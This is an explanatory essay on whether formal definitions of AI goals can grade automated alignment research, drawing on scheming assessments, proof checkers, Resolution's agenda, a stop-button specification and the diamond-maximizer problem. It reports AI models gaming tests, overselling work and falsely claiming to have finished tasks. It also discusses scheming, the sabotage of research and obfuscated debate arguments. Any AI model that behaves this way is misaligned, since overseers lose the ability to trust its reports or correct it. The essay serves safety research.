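# Can formal definitions of AI goals be used to grade AI-produced alignment research?

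## Why AI-produced safety research is hard to grade, and what a formal specification is

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Some of it deals with faults in present systems, such as deceiving or flattering users. Other work looks ahead to much more capable systems, which could do greater harm. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control as examples of the catastrophes to prevent.

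Until recently people did nearly all of this work. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Leike, then at OpenAI, described his team's plan to train an AI system to do alignment research at roughly human level, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. By 2026 parts of such a plan were running. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that proposed and ran experiments on an open alignment problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults that benchmarks can measure. Alignment research done largely or wholly by AI systems is called automated alignment research.

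AI agents can produce results faster than people can check them, so someone has to decide which to believe. Benchmarks can count particular failures, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". One proposal is to write a mathematical statement of what a well-aligned AI would aim at, or of a safety property it would have, and to grade research by whether it provably comes closer to meeting it. The statement would give people a fixed standard for scoring or ranking pieces of research.

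### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) was published in May 2026 by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms taken from Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is also fuzzy, because it is hard to write down exactly what makes the answer right, but people do it well. AI-produced safety research is hard to grade when it involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which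 human judgement is systematically flawed.

Scientists have often made wrong judgments and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Alignment researchers may not have that long, because if they judge a dangerous system safe, its developer may deploy it and it could cause harm before they find the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) contrasts this with capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able. A capabilities idea may be hard to judge in advance, but its effect eventually shows up in benchmark scores. Nobody can run the equivalent test for alignment, which would mean releasing a misaligned superintelligence and watching what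 it does.

Researchers therefore measure proxies, quantities that stand in for the thing they care about. They test whether a model answers honestly, study "model organisms" (models deliberately given a fault), or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how much a good result on the proxy implies about behaviour in the world, which is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Some work that looks precise also depends on fuzzy judgements. For example, an agent that automatically searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

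All this evidence goes into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. An AI is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. In the programme they imagine, each generation of agents helps people assess the next, which then joins the workforce that assesses the one after. They assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. Even so, the assessment can be wrong, either because individual results contain errors that no reviewer caught or because people combine sound results badly.

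Their example of combining evidence badly is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI is not scheming. If we treat the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, which says that an AI assistant acts as a human-like character it learned in training. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers is undermined at once.

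To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the odds of scheming start even and each paper halves them. Ten independent papers bring the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the theory the papers share is false, and that if it is, they carry no information. The probability of scheming becomes 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or roughly 5%, about fifty times higher. An eleventh paper built on the same theory would barely change it. Real dependencies can be harder to see. They can link a group of papers even when no two are correlated, and they can appear suddenly. If the next model learns to steer its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

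Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research are likely to be harder to spot.

1. Developers train agents on human approval, which pushes the agents' work towards looking right to human judges. The errors that remain are the ones those judges tend not to notice.
2. Agents make alien mistakes. One might save a test for scheming in a file named scheming_test.py and so tip off the model under test, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do and a reviewer might not think to check.
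3. Agents share weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour), training processes and data, so their errors tend to run the same way.
4. Agents produce a great deal of research. A larger body of evidence has more room for tangled dependencies, and reviewers in a hurry miss more.
5. Aligning a superintelligence may take arguments that people cannot follow at all, in which case no human reviewer can find the error.

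These arguments are based on how developers build agents, not on measurements, and the same paper lists tests of agents against a human baseline among the experiments still to do. Researchers' observations of existing models are consistent with the arguments. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reported in April 2026 that AIs often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues add figures from developers' own reports of the same month. On coding tasks that had no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such lapses fairly easily, but the worry is about tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

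More human feedback will not fix this, because on such tasks approval is a poor sign of correctness. The paper considers two other approaches. One is to train agents on easier tasks with checkable answers and rely on the skill carrying over to hard tasks. But developers can't tell whether it has unless someone can grade the hard tasks or has a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether it will. The other is scalable oversight, a family of methods that make hard work easier for people to judge, such as having two AIs debate a question until the dispute comes down to one small point. Some of these points are still matters of judgement, though, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

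### Which research people can already check

A formal standard would try to replace the fuzzy judgement with a precise one. How much alignment research would allow this depends on how people can evaluate it. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research on that basis.

In what Carlsmith calls number-go-up work, the main question is whether some crisp, quantitative metric improved. Much capabilities research is of this kind, as is some alignment research, such as work to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users. In normal science, people ask looser questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, but experiments can settle many of them. This category includes physics, biology, and much current alignment research. Carlsmith also includes mathematics, because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established.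 In the remaining category, conceptual research, evaluators have to rely on thinking and argument more than on experiment or proof. His standard cases are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes the analysis of possible threats, overall strategies, and attempts to make a notion like agency precise.

The division depends on how the research can be checked, not on how hard or abstract the thinking was. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

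People have a fairly strong record of agreeing on progress in the sciences but a weak one in philosophy and politics. So Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment, formal methods, or both. He would have AI systems do a huge amount of this research and use the results to help automate the rest of alignment research, for example by testing scalable oversight and improving tools for detecting scheming.

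Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues, and they disagree largely about how far experimental results generalize. He thinks empirical alignment research is about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, with the advantage that researchers can look inside a model and rerun it at computer speed. Bowkis's group could accept all of those experiments as sound and still object to extending their results from a test setting to a deployed system more capable than any that people have tested. Carlsmith partly agrees. He considers a safety case (the argument that a system is safe enough to use) at least partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine diverse evidence into one estimate of risk.

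Choosing a metric raises the same problem at the other end of the research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes metric design as conceptual work, even though experimenters do it all the time, and thinks conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants AI systems to take over far more of the tasks where the goal is to raise a number, but has the same reservation that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and why.

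### A specification for a sorting program

Formal methods, the other means of checking in Carlsmith's recommendation, have a long history in software. A formal specification is a statement in a precise mathematical language of what a system must do or must never do. Take a program that should sort a list of numbers, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. A natural first attempt at a specification is "the output is in order". Write *x* for the input list and *y* for the output list. The specification then reads:

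for all positions *i* and *j* in *y*, if *i* < *j* then *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ.

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets the specification on every input, because an empty list has no pair of numbers in the wrong order. This is a vacuous truth, meaning a statement of the form "if A then B" that holds only because A never happens. A program that always returns [1, 2, 3] also meets the specification, but not vacuously, because its output contains pairs of numbers and they are in the right order.

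Adding the condition "the output is a rearrangement of the input" fixes the specification. More precisely, every number must occur in *y* as many times as it occurs in *x*. Requiring only that the two lists contain the same numbers would allow a program to turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], losing the repeated 3. With both conditions, each input has exactly one acceptable output, and an empty list is acceptable only for an empty input.

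Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its formal specification, usually with a machine checking the proof. Testing a sorting program on a million lists shows only that it works on those lists, while a proof covers every possible list. For a simple program, the proof is short. Insertion sort, for example, sets aside the first number, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the first number just before the first entry that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. It can be proved correct by induction. The first step is to show that the program handles an empty list correctly. The second is to show that if the rest of the list has been sorted correctly, inserting the number leaves the whole list in order with nothing lost or added. Since every list can be built from the empty one by adding one number at a time, the program sorts every list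 correctly.

A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Its users do not have to trust the proof's author or even understand the argument. This makes proof checkers attractive for grading the work of AI agents. Several of the five reasons above depend on what human reviewers find persuasive, fail to notice or cannot follow, and none of that affects whether a step in a proof obeys the rules.

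But a proof checker would also accept a proof that the empty-list program meets the first specification. That proof would be correct, because the fault is in the specification. Finding the fault requires validation, which means checking that a specification describes what its writers intended. No proof about the system can establish that. Validation is easy for the sorting program, because someone can run it on [3, 1, 2], get an empty list back and see that this isn't what they wanted. People can also prove facts about the specification itself, for instance that it allows only one output for each input, but somebody still has to know that this is what the writers intended.

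Even the repaired version may fall short of what they wanted, because it sets no limit on running time. A program that tries one ordering after another until it finds the right one meets the specification. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second could take 77 years.

A formal goal is a formal specification of what an AI should aim at, or of a safety property it should have. Such goals are hard to validate. In a footnote to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith imagines AI systems generating alignment-relevant theorems for a machine to check, and he does not count this work as conceptual. But he adds that much of the contribution of formal alignment work so far is supposed to be the formalisation itself, which means capturing an intuitive concept in rigorous mathematics. Formal methods cannot evaluate whether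 the mathematics captures the concept, so he classes that part as closer to conceptual research. Doubts about human judgement on fuzzy tasks therefore also apply to the formal goals used for grading.

Two of the Security Institute paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are pursuing theory anyway. They are among the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit announced in June 2026 that plans to automate alignment research with both theory and experiment. The founders consider one proof worth a thousand experiments for deciding which automated research is promising. They say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Because their theories will be toy versions of real AI systems, they expect that an experiment could add to their confidence even after a formal proof.

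## What it would mean to grade research against a formal goal

A formal goal would do for alignment research what a specification does for a sorting program. A research report recommends some method *M*, such as a way of training a model, and the grader asks for a proof that systems built with *M* meet a written statement *S*. The proof will rest on assumptions, *A*. Grading research this way makes sense if five premises are true:

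1. People can write a formal goal *S* that captures enough of what they want from an AI.
2. They can turn research outputs into claims of the form "under assumptions *A*, method *M* yields a system satisfying *S*".
3. AI systems can find proofs or refutations of such claims.
4. Checking the proofs is cheap and reliable.
5. The assumptions *A* hold where people use the system.

If all five premises hold, the grade does not depend on who did the research. Carlsmith separates judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it, and thinks most real evaluation mixes the two. With a proof, people can judge the research alone, which helps when it comes from an AI system they have no particular reason to trust. But each premise can fail on its own, often without any fault in the proof.

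### Writing the goal and stating the claim

The more ambitious a goal is, the more it has to capture. Existing formal goals range from single safety properties to definitions of everything an AI should aim at. In a 2026 interview for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Tom Reed asked Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, about the most ambitious kind: whether people will be able to specify a superintelligence's utility function, the mathematical ranking of outcomes that it acts on, if all the alignment research works. "Oh, no," Irving replied. He thinks nobody will reach that precision until it is too late, and hopes people won't need it. Miranda (2026) is more optimistic in *Asking the Right Question*, and suspects that mathematics can express most of what people care about, including love. If a goal leaves something out, a system can meet the goal and still do harm in the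 way it doesn't cover, just as the empty-list program met its specification without sorting anything.

Some theoretical research already fits the form in the second premise. Resolution aims to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees. Such a theorem would state that a training protocol, such as one in which AIs debate each other, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Here *M* is the protocol, *S* is the low chance of unsafe behaviour, and *A* includes whatever the theorem assumes about training. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some algorithms that learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to prove them for neural networks either.

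Other research fits this approach badly. A survey of possible threats has no method *M* to make a claim about. An experiment in which a model lied less often after training does have a method, but its result covers only the test questions, and someone would need a theory to connect that result to *S*.

Even in pure mathematics, the statement that is formally proved can be narrower than the theorem a paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, fewer than half of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the mathematics blog Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never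 claimed that the code did more. But someone who graded the papers by whether Lean accepted the attached file would have given this one full marks for proving the conjecture, even though Lean hadn't checked that proof.

Translation can also be laborious in unexpected places. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes a short, elegant proof about problems that computers can solve quickly with the help of random choices. Claude could formalise the clever probabilistic part without great difficulty. The trouble came in showing that a computer can evaluate a certain formula, made of simple operations on bits, in a reasonable time, a step so obvious that an earlier post had left it out. Claims about what an AI system will do within a limited time could involve many steps like this. The work may be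 getting easier quickly, though. Before the post went up, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of one of the results that had prompted it.

### Finding and checking proofs

The best evidence that AI can find the proofs is from autumn 2026, when one of OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition has three parts, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth: for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

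As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm has a running time of roughly

2^(O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)).

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI published a Lean proof for a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic released its own refutation, and the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler refutations.

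*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the October release covered 372 open problems. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic model finished translating a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges. But provers still fail often, and Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received. A grader would therefore need three verdicts: proved, refuted and open. An open claim may be false, or true but too hard for the prover. Miranda adds that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof.

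The mathematical successes also started from well-posed questions. Complexity theorists had agreed for 27 years on what the Exponential Time Hypothesis meant, so Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, could compare the Lean statement with the intended one a day after the announcement and confirm that it was correct for the weaker bound. Alignment has few questions that are this well-posed, so strong provers make the third premise plausible but don't help much with the first two.

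Checking a proof takes little human effort because a proof checker runs on its own, but the checker is not infallible. In 2026 Lean's developers had to explain a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code is informative, but that people should run some tests before relying on code an AI wrote, and that nobody had systematically done so for much of OpenAI's release. Papers without Lean code have risks too. OpenAI's release included three that their publishers later retracted because of a sign error.

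### What happens to a proof when its assumption is false

The refutation also shows what the fifth premise guards against. For years, researchers had proved theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard too". One concerned Clique, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. If the hypothesis held, Clique on a network of *n* points would need time exponential in *n*. The proof is still correct, but the hypothesis is false, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to think that Clique is hard. Clique may still be hard, as Fortnow points out, but someone would have to show that another way.

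Experts had not expected this. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft about similar conjectures, including one on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The draft calls the 3SUM conjecture widely believed, on the grounds that many people had looked for a much faster algorithm without finding one and that the writer thought none existed. An AI-found proof overturned that conjecture too.

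In these cases mathematicians could at least prove that the assumption was false. But no proof can settle an assumption about the physical world, such as that a signal will reach a machine or that a neural network will learn in a certain way. People have to test it by observation.

### Pass marks, rankings and counterexamples

People could use a formal goal in three ways, which make different demands on it.

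The most demanding way to use a formal goal *S* is as a pass mark, where research passes if someone proves that its method yields a system satisfying *S*. A pass justifies deploying a system only if any system that satisfies *S* is good enough for what people want. This use requires all five premises to hold.

Graders could also use a formal goal to rank research. Suppose one report proves that its method guarantees *S*₁ under assumptions *A*₁, and another proves that a different method guarantees *S*₂ under assumptions *A*₂. The first theorem is at least as strong as the second if it needs no more assumptions (*A*₂ ⇒ *A*₁) and guarantees no less (*S*₁ ⇒ *S*₂). Often this test can't rank the two. For example, if one method is safe as long as its operators are honest and the other is safe as long as the network stays up, neither assumption implies the other. To say that one report comes "closer"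 to the goal, graders also need a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of violating *S*. Even then, two limits are comparable only if they refer to the same range of situations.

The least demanding use of *S* is to find counterexamples. For this, *S* only has to be a condition that any acceptable system would satisfy. If a prover finds a case in which a method produces a system that violates *S*, the method has a fault, even if *S* leaves out a lot. For example, the stop-button rule later in this section is far from a complete definition of a good AI, but an agent that breaks it is unacceptable.

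Irving values results of this kind and compares them with the barriers in complexity theory, which are proofs that whole families of techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP. His example from alignment is the problem of obfuscated arguments. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the flaw, then asking why the opponent could not point to one. Barnes's team had fixed earlier weaknesses in the debate rules but got stuck on this one. Irving says the problem is easy to express in a theoretical model and could affect any method in which AIs help people supervise AIs. A team with a new method can therefore ask whether it fails in the same way before training anything.

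### Four qualities of a yardstick

For any of these uses, people need to know how good the yardstick is. Its validity is the degree to which research that scores better is also better at producing the systems people want. Its coverage is the share of the research needing judgement that it can score. Its resolution is its ability to tell rival pieces of research apart when one is better. Its resistance to being optimised against is the degree to which its scores stay informative when AI systems work hard to raise them.

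The Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates two of these. The statement "the hypothesis is false" has poor resolution as a grading standard, because it gives the same mark to every correct refutation, including OpenAI's, O'Donnell's, and the elementary one reported a month later in Cook's (2026) *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Yet O'Donnell deliberately aimed for simplicity, and Fortnow recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's proof. OpenAI seems to accept that mathematicians want more than a correct proof. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

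Anyone who wanted a faster 3-SAT solver would face a validity problem. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, the fraction that multiplies *n* is still about 0.97 at a million variables, which saves almost nothing. Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input. An asymptotic guarantee of AI safety could likewise be true for large enough amounts of training but uninformative about any amount that a developer can afford.

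Irving illustrates resistance with an example from Go. If developers train a Go program only to beat one opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that work on that opponent but gets worse at the game and loses badly to strong players. A formal goal helps here because a sound checker rejects false arguments. But *S* is fixed too, like the opponent, and an AI system may find ways to satisfy it that its writers never considered.

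### Three reports on a stop button

Suppose that *S* reads "if someone presses the stop button, the agent halts within one step". Write P(*t*) for "someone presses the button at step *t*" and H(*t*) for "the agent has halted by step *t*". Then *S* becomes:

for every possible run and every step *t*, P(*t*) ⇒ H(*t* + 1).

Three AI-written reports arrive, each about a different agent.

Report A proves from the agent's code that R(*t*) ⇒ H(*t* + 1), where R(*t*) means "the signal from the button reaches the agent at step *t*". It assumes that the signal always arrives, or P(*t*) ⇒ R(*t*). Together, the two implications give *S*.

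Report B describes 1,000 test runs in which the testers pressed the button and the agent halted every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The bound assumes that the runs were independent and resemble actual use. A failure rate at that bound would mean about 3,000 failures in a million presses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

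Report C also contains a proof, but its agent's button is under a welded steel cover, so nobody can ever press it. P(*t*) is therefore false at every step, and *S* is vacuously true.

If we grade by *S* alone, Report C scores as well as Report A, and both score higher than Report B, which proves nothing. Ranking the proofs by their assumptions gives a worse result. Report C then ranks first, because its proof does not assume that the signal arrives.

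They also differ in one clause, which requires that someone be able to press the button at every step while the agent is running. Formally, every state that the running agent can reach must have at least one possible next step in which P is true. The press only has to be possible, so nobody has to press the button in any particular run.

| Report | Evidence | Grade by *S* alone | Grade by *S* with the added clause |
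|---|---|---|---|
| A | Proof, if the signal arrives | Pass | Pass, if its model lets people press the button at any step |
| B | 1,000 tests, no failure | No proof | No proof |
| C | Proof, with a button nobody can press | Pass | Fail |

Engineers have automatic checks for vacuous proofs, and these would probably catch Report C. But an agent that never starts meets *S*, because it has always halted, and it meets the added clause too, because it is never running. To exclude it, the goal would have to require some useful work, and whoever writes that requirement will have to say what counts as useful.

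The order of A and B is also less secure than the grades make it seem. Suppose a bad wire loses the signal in 1% of presses. Report A's theorem is still correct, but its agent keeps running in those cases. If testers tried the same wire 1,000 times, they would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of seeing no failure. The best plan is to combine the methods. Given Report A's proof, testers need to check only whether the signal arrives, and they don't have to repeat the tests for each new kind of task as long as the code stays the same.

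### Resolution's case for theory

Resolution makes the best-developed current case for using theory to judge automated research. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, launched the group, originally called Sequent. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, although the founders had described most AI companies' approaches to alignment as "essentially reactive". The charitable funder Coefficient Giving has since granted the group up to $160 million, $52 million of it dependent on hiring and computing needs.

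Irving gives two main reasons why the founders trust theory to filter automated research. The first is that AI systems are best at tasks where a machine can verify the answer, as it can with proofs, so theory may be easier to automate than experiment. The second is that theory can describe systems that do not exist yet. Experimenters have to work with present models, and Irving expects behaviour to change once AI passes human level. Researchers can already write down a simplified mathematical model of a superhuman AI and ask whether a method for supervising it would still work. Irving says nobody can currently prove that any method in use would work, even in a toy setting.

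Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that theory has more sources of ground truth than pushing up a measured score does. Combining theory with experiment also means a false result must pass two different kinds of filter.

This is a good argument for using formal statements to find counterexamples, and perhaps for some ranking, but it gives much less support to a pass mark. If a method fails in a simple model, its inventors should explain why, but a method that succeeds there may still fail in a real network, where the model's assumptions may not hold. Resolution knows this, and hopes to bring real training closer to the conditions of its theorems even if it never fully meets them. The founders' rate of a thousand experiments to one proof is a belief that isn't based on measurements. They also say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even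 if the AI systems involved are not scheming.

Reed put to Irving the common objection that theory may not apply to a problem as poorly specified as alignment. Irving answered that AI companies neglect theory because experiments have served machine learning well for decades, and that this experience may not carry over to superhuman systems. This explains the neglect but does not answer the objection. His remarks on definitions come closer. He says few people have tried to define the basic concepts of alignment, so good definitions might be fairly shallow and quick to find. People could then concentrate on choosing definitions while AI systems generate conjectures and prove them or find counterexamples. One reader of the launch announcement wanted Resolution to go further and study what a strong AI should aim at, since the answer would inform all the other research.

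### Miranda's case for checking the question

Miranda proposes the same division of labour for human oversight in general, with the verifier checking the answer and people checking the question. His example, in April 2026, was Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a long proof that most people can't audit. If the proof is in Lean, a person only has to check that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. Five months later, Anthropic's model produced such a proof.

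Two of Miranda's colleagues had raised worries about AI research assistants in general. One pointed out that models write faster than anyone can read, so people start to skim and trust the output. Another had seen students who were sure they had found something but could neither explain it nor spot the errors. Miranda accepts both points and thinks they matter more under his scheme, because the person now has to understand the question properly. He considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof. But there is much less to understand in the statement, its definitions and its assumptions than in the whole argument.

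How much smaller depends on the subject. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and anyone who knows what a power is can check a translation of it. A statement that an AI never deceives its users may be just as short, but its meaning depends on a definition of "deceive" that may run to pages and that experts may disagree on. Even the stop-button rule, which has no difficult words, allowed an agent with a welded cover.

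Mathematicians who are enthusiastic about Lean have similar concerns about definitions and haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, and they would welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics. But they object to calls to do it as quickly as possible, because they think rushing would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources.

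## Formal definitions of the whole goal

A few researchers have tried to write down everything a very capable AI should aim at. Most of them wanted a target for the AI to pursue, not a standard for marking research, and these are different jobs. A target only has to rank outcomes, so that the AI prefers better worlds to worse ones. A grader also needs to know which outcomes each piece of research would lead to. If *U* is the formal goal, and two reports recommend methods *M*₁ and *M*₂, the first report is better when

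E[*U* | *M*₁] > E[*U* | *M*₂].

Here E[*U* | *M*] is the probability-weighted average of *U* over everything that might follow from building an AI with method *M*. Both sides of this inequality can be unknown even when *U* is defined exactly.

### Making as much diamond as possible

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early theoretical work on alignment, began with a deliberately simple goal. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), by Nate Soares, imagines an extremely powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and a lot of money. Soares thought that if people could program it to reliably achieve something simple, such as producing as much diamond as possible, a large share of alignment research would be complete. He compared this to working out how to fire a cannonball into orbit around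 a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere, which people must be able to do before they are ready to aim a rocket at the Moon.

Diamond seemed a good choice because chemistry gives it a crisp definition. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article from a website that explained alignment problems, counts a carbon atom as diamond while it has covalent bonds (bonds made by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The value of a whole history *h* of the universe is then

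*U*(*h*) = Σ *T*(*c*, *h*), summed over all carbon atoms *c*,

where *T*(*c*, *h*) is the time that atom *c* spends in that state, measured along its own path through spacetime.

Even this definition counts some carbon that isn't diamond. Neopentane is a gas at room temperature. Each molecule has five carbon atoms, and the middle one is bonded to the other four, so that atom counts as diamond under the definition. An AI that wanted to maximise *U* would still do better to make real diamond, where nearly every carbon atom counts instead of one in five. But a judge who used *U* to compare the modest output of two factories might rank the one that made neopentane higher. Arbital's article requires only that the maximum be something people would recognise as diamond. That is enough if *U* is a goal to be maximised, but not if it is used to grade output that falls far short of the maximum.

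A worse problem appears when the AI changes its ontology, the set of basic things in its model of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. First, people may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, so they can define carbon in terms of protons, and protons in terms of quarks, without reaching the most basic level. Second, even if they know what diamond is, they may not know how to find it in the AI's model.

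LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, another version of the article, describes an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. The agent has unlimited computing power and explains everything it observes with simulated universes made of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them before discovering the nucleus. Suppose its memory represents each carbon atom by the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Its programmers can then tell it to maximise the number of 6s that have exactly four other 6s on their lists.

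Now the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses includes nuclei or quantum fields, so the simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent will try to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. It will attach no value to the carbon around us, because that carbon doesn't fit its definition of carbon.

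A person in the same position would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons. The article calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. Letting the agent consider more kinds of universe doesn't solve the problem. AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that could predict its sensory input, but no general rule can locate diamonds inside an arbitrary program. If its programmers reward it for pictures of diamonds, it can take over its own webcam. If they tell it to ask them when in doubt, it first has to work out what "programmers" refers to in the new physics.

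Rebinding can also require a value judgement. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but a definition that excluded it would also be consistent with physics. The LessWrong version compares this choice to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental parts that people have.

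The diamond problem can rank some theoretical research. A design that provably maximises diamond both in universes made of classical atoms and in those made of nuclei and electrons is better than one that works only for classical atoms. This ranks progress on stating a goal and making an agent pursue it, which is what Soares wanted. But the problem can't be used to score most experiments on present models, and an AI that maximised diamond would be a disaster for everyone. The research agenda that included the problem is now defunct, and MIRI has turned to policy and public communication.

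### Coherent extrapolated volition

The more ambitious definitions grew out of an informal proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster and were closer to their own ideals. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

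It is much harder to say what Fred would want if he were wiser and had spent years discussing the future with everyone else. Yudkowsky called the procedure for working this out the "dynamic" and admitted it was "something complicated" that he had not defined, but he named three quantities it should track. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

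The proposal weights individual volitions by their strength and clarity, so a firm, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must either leave the problem pending and call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

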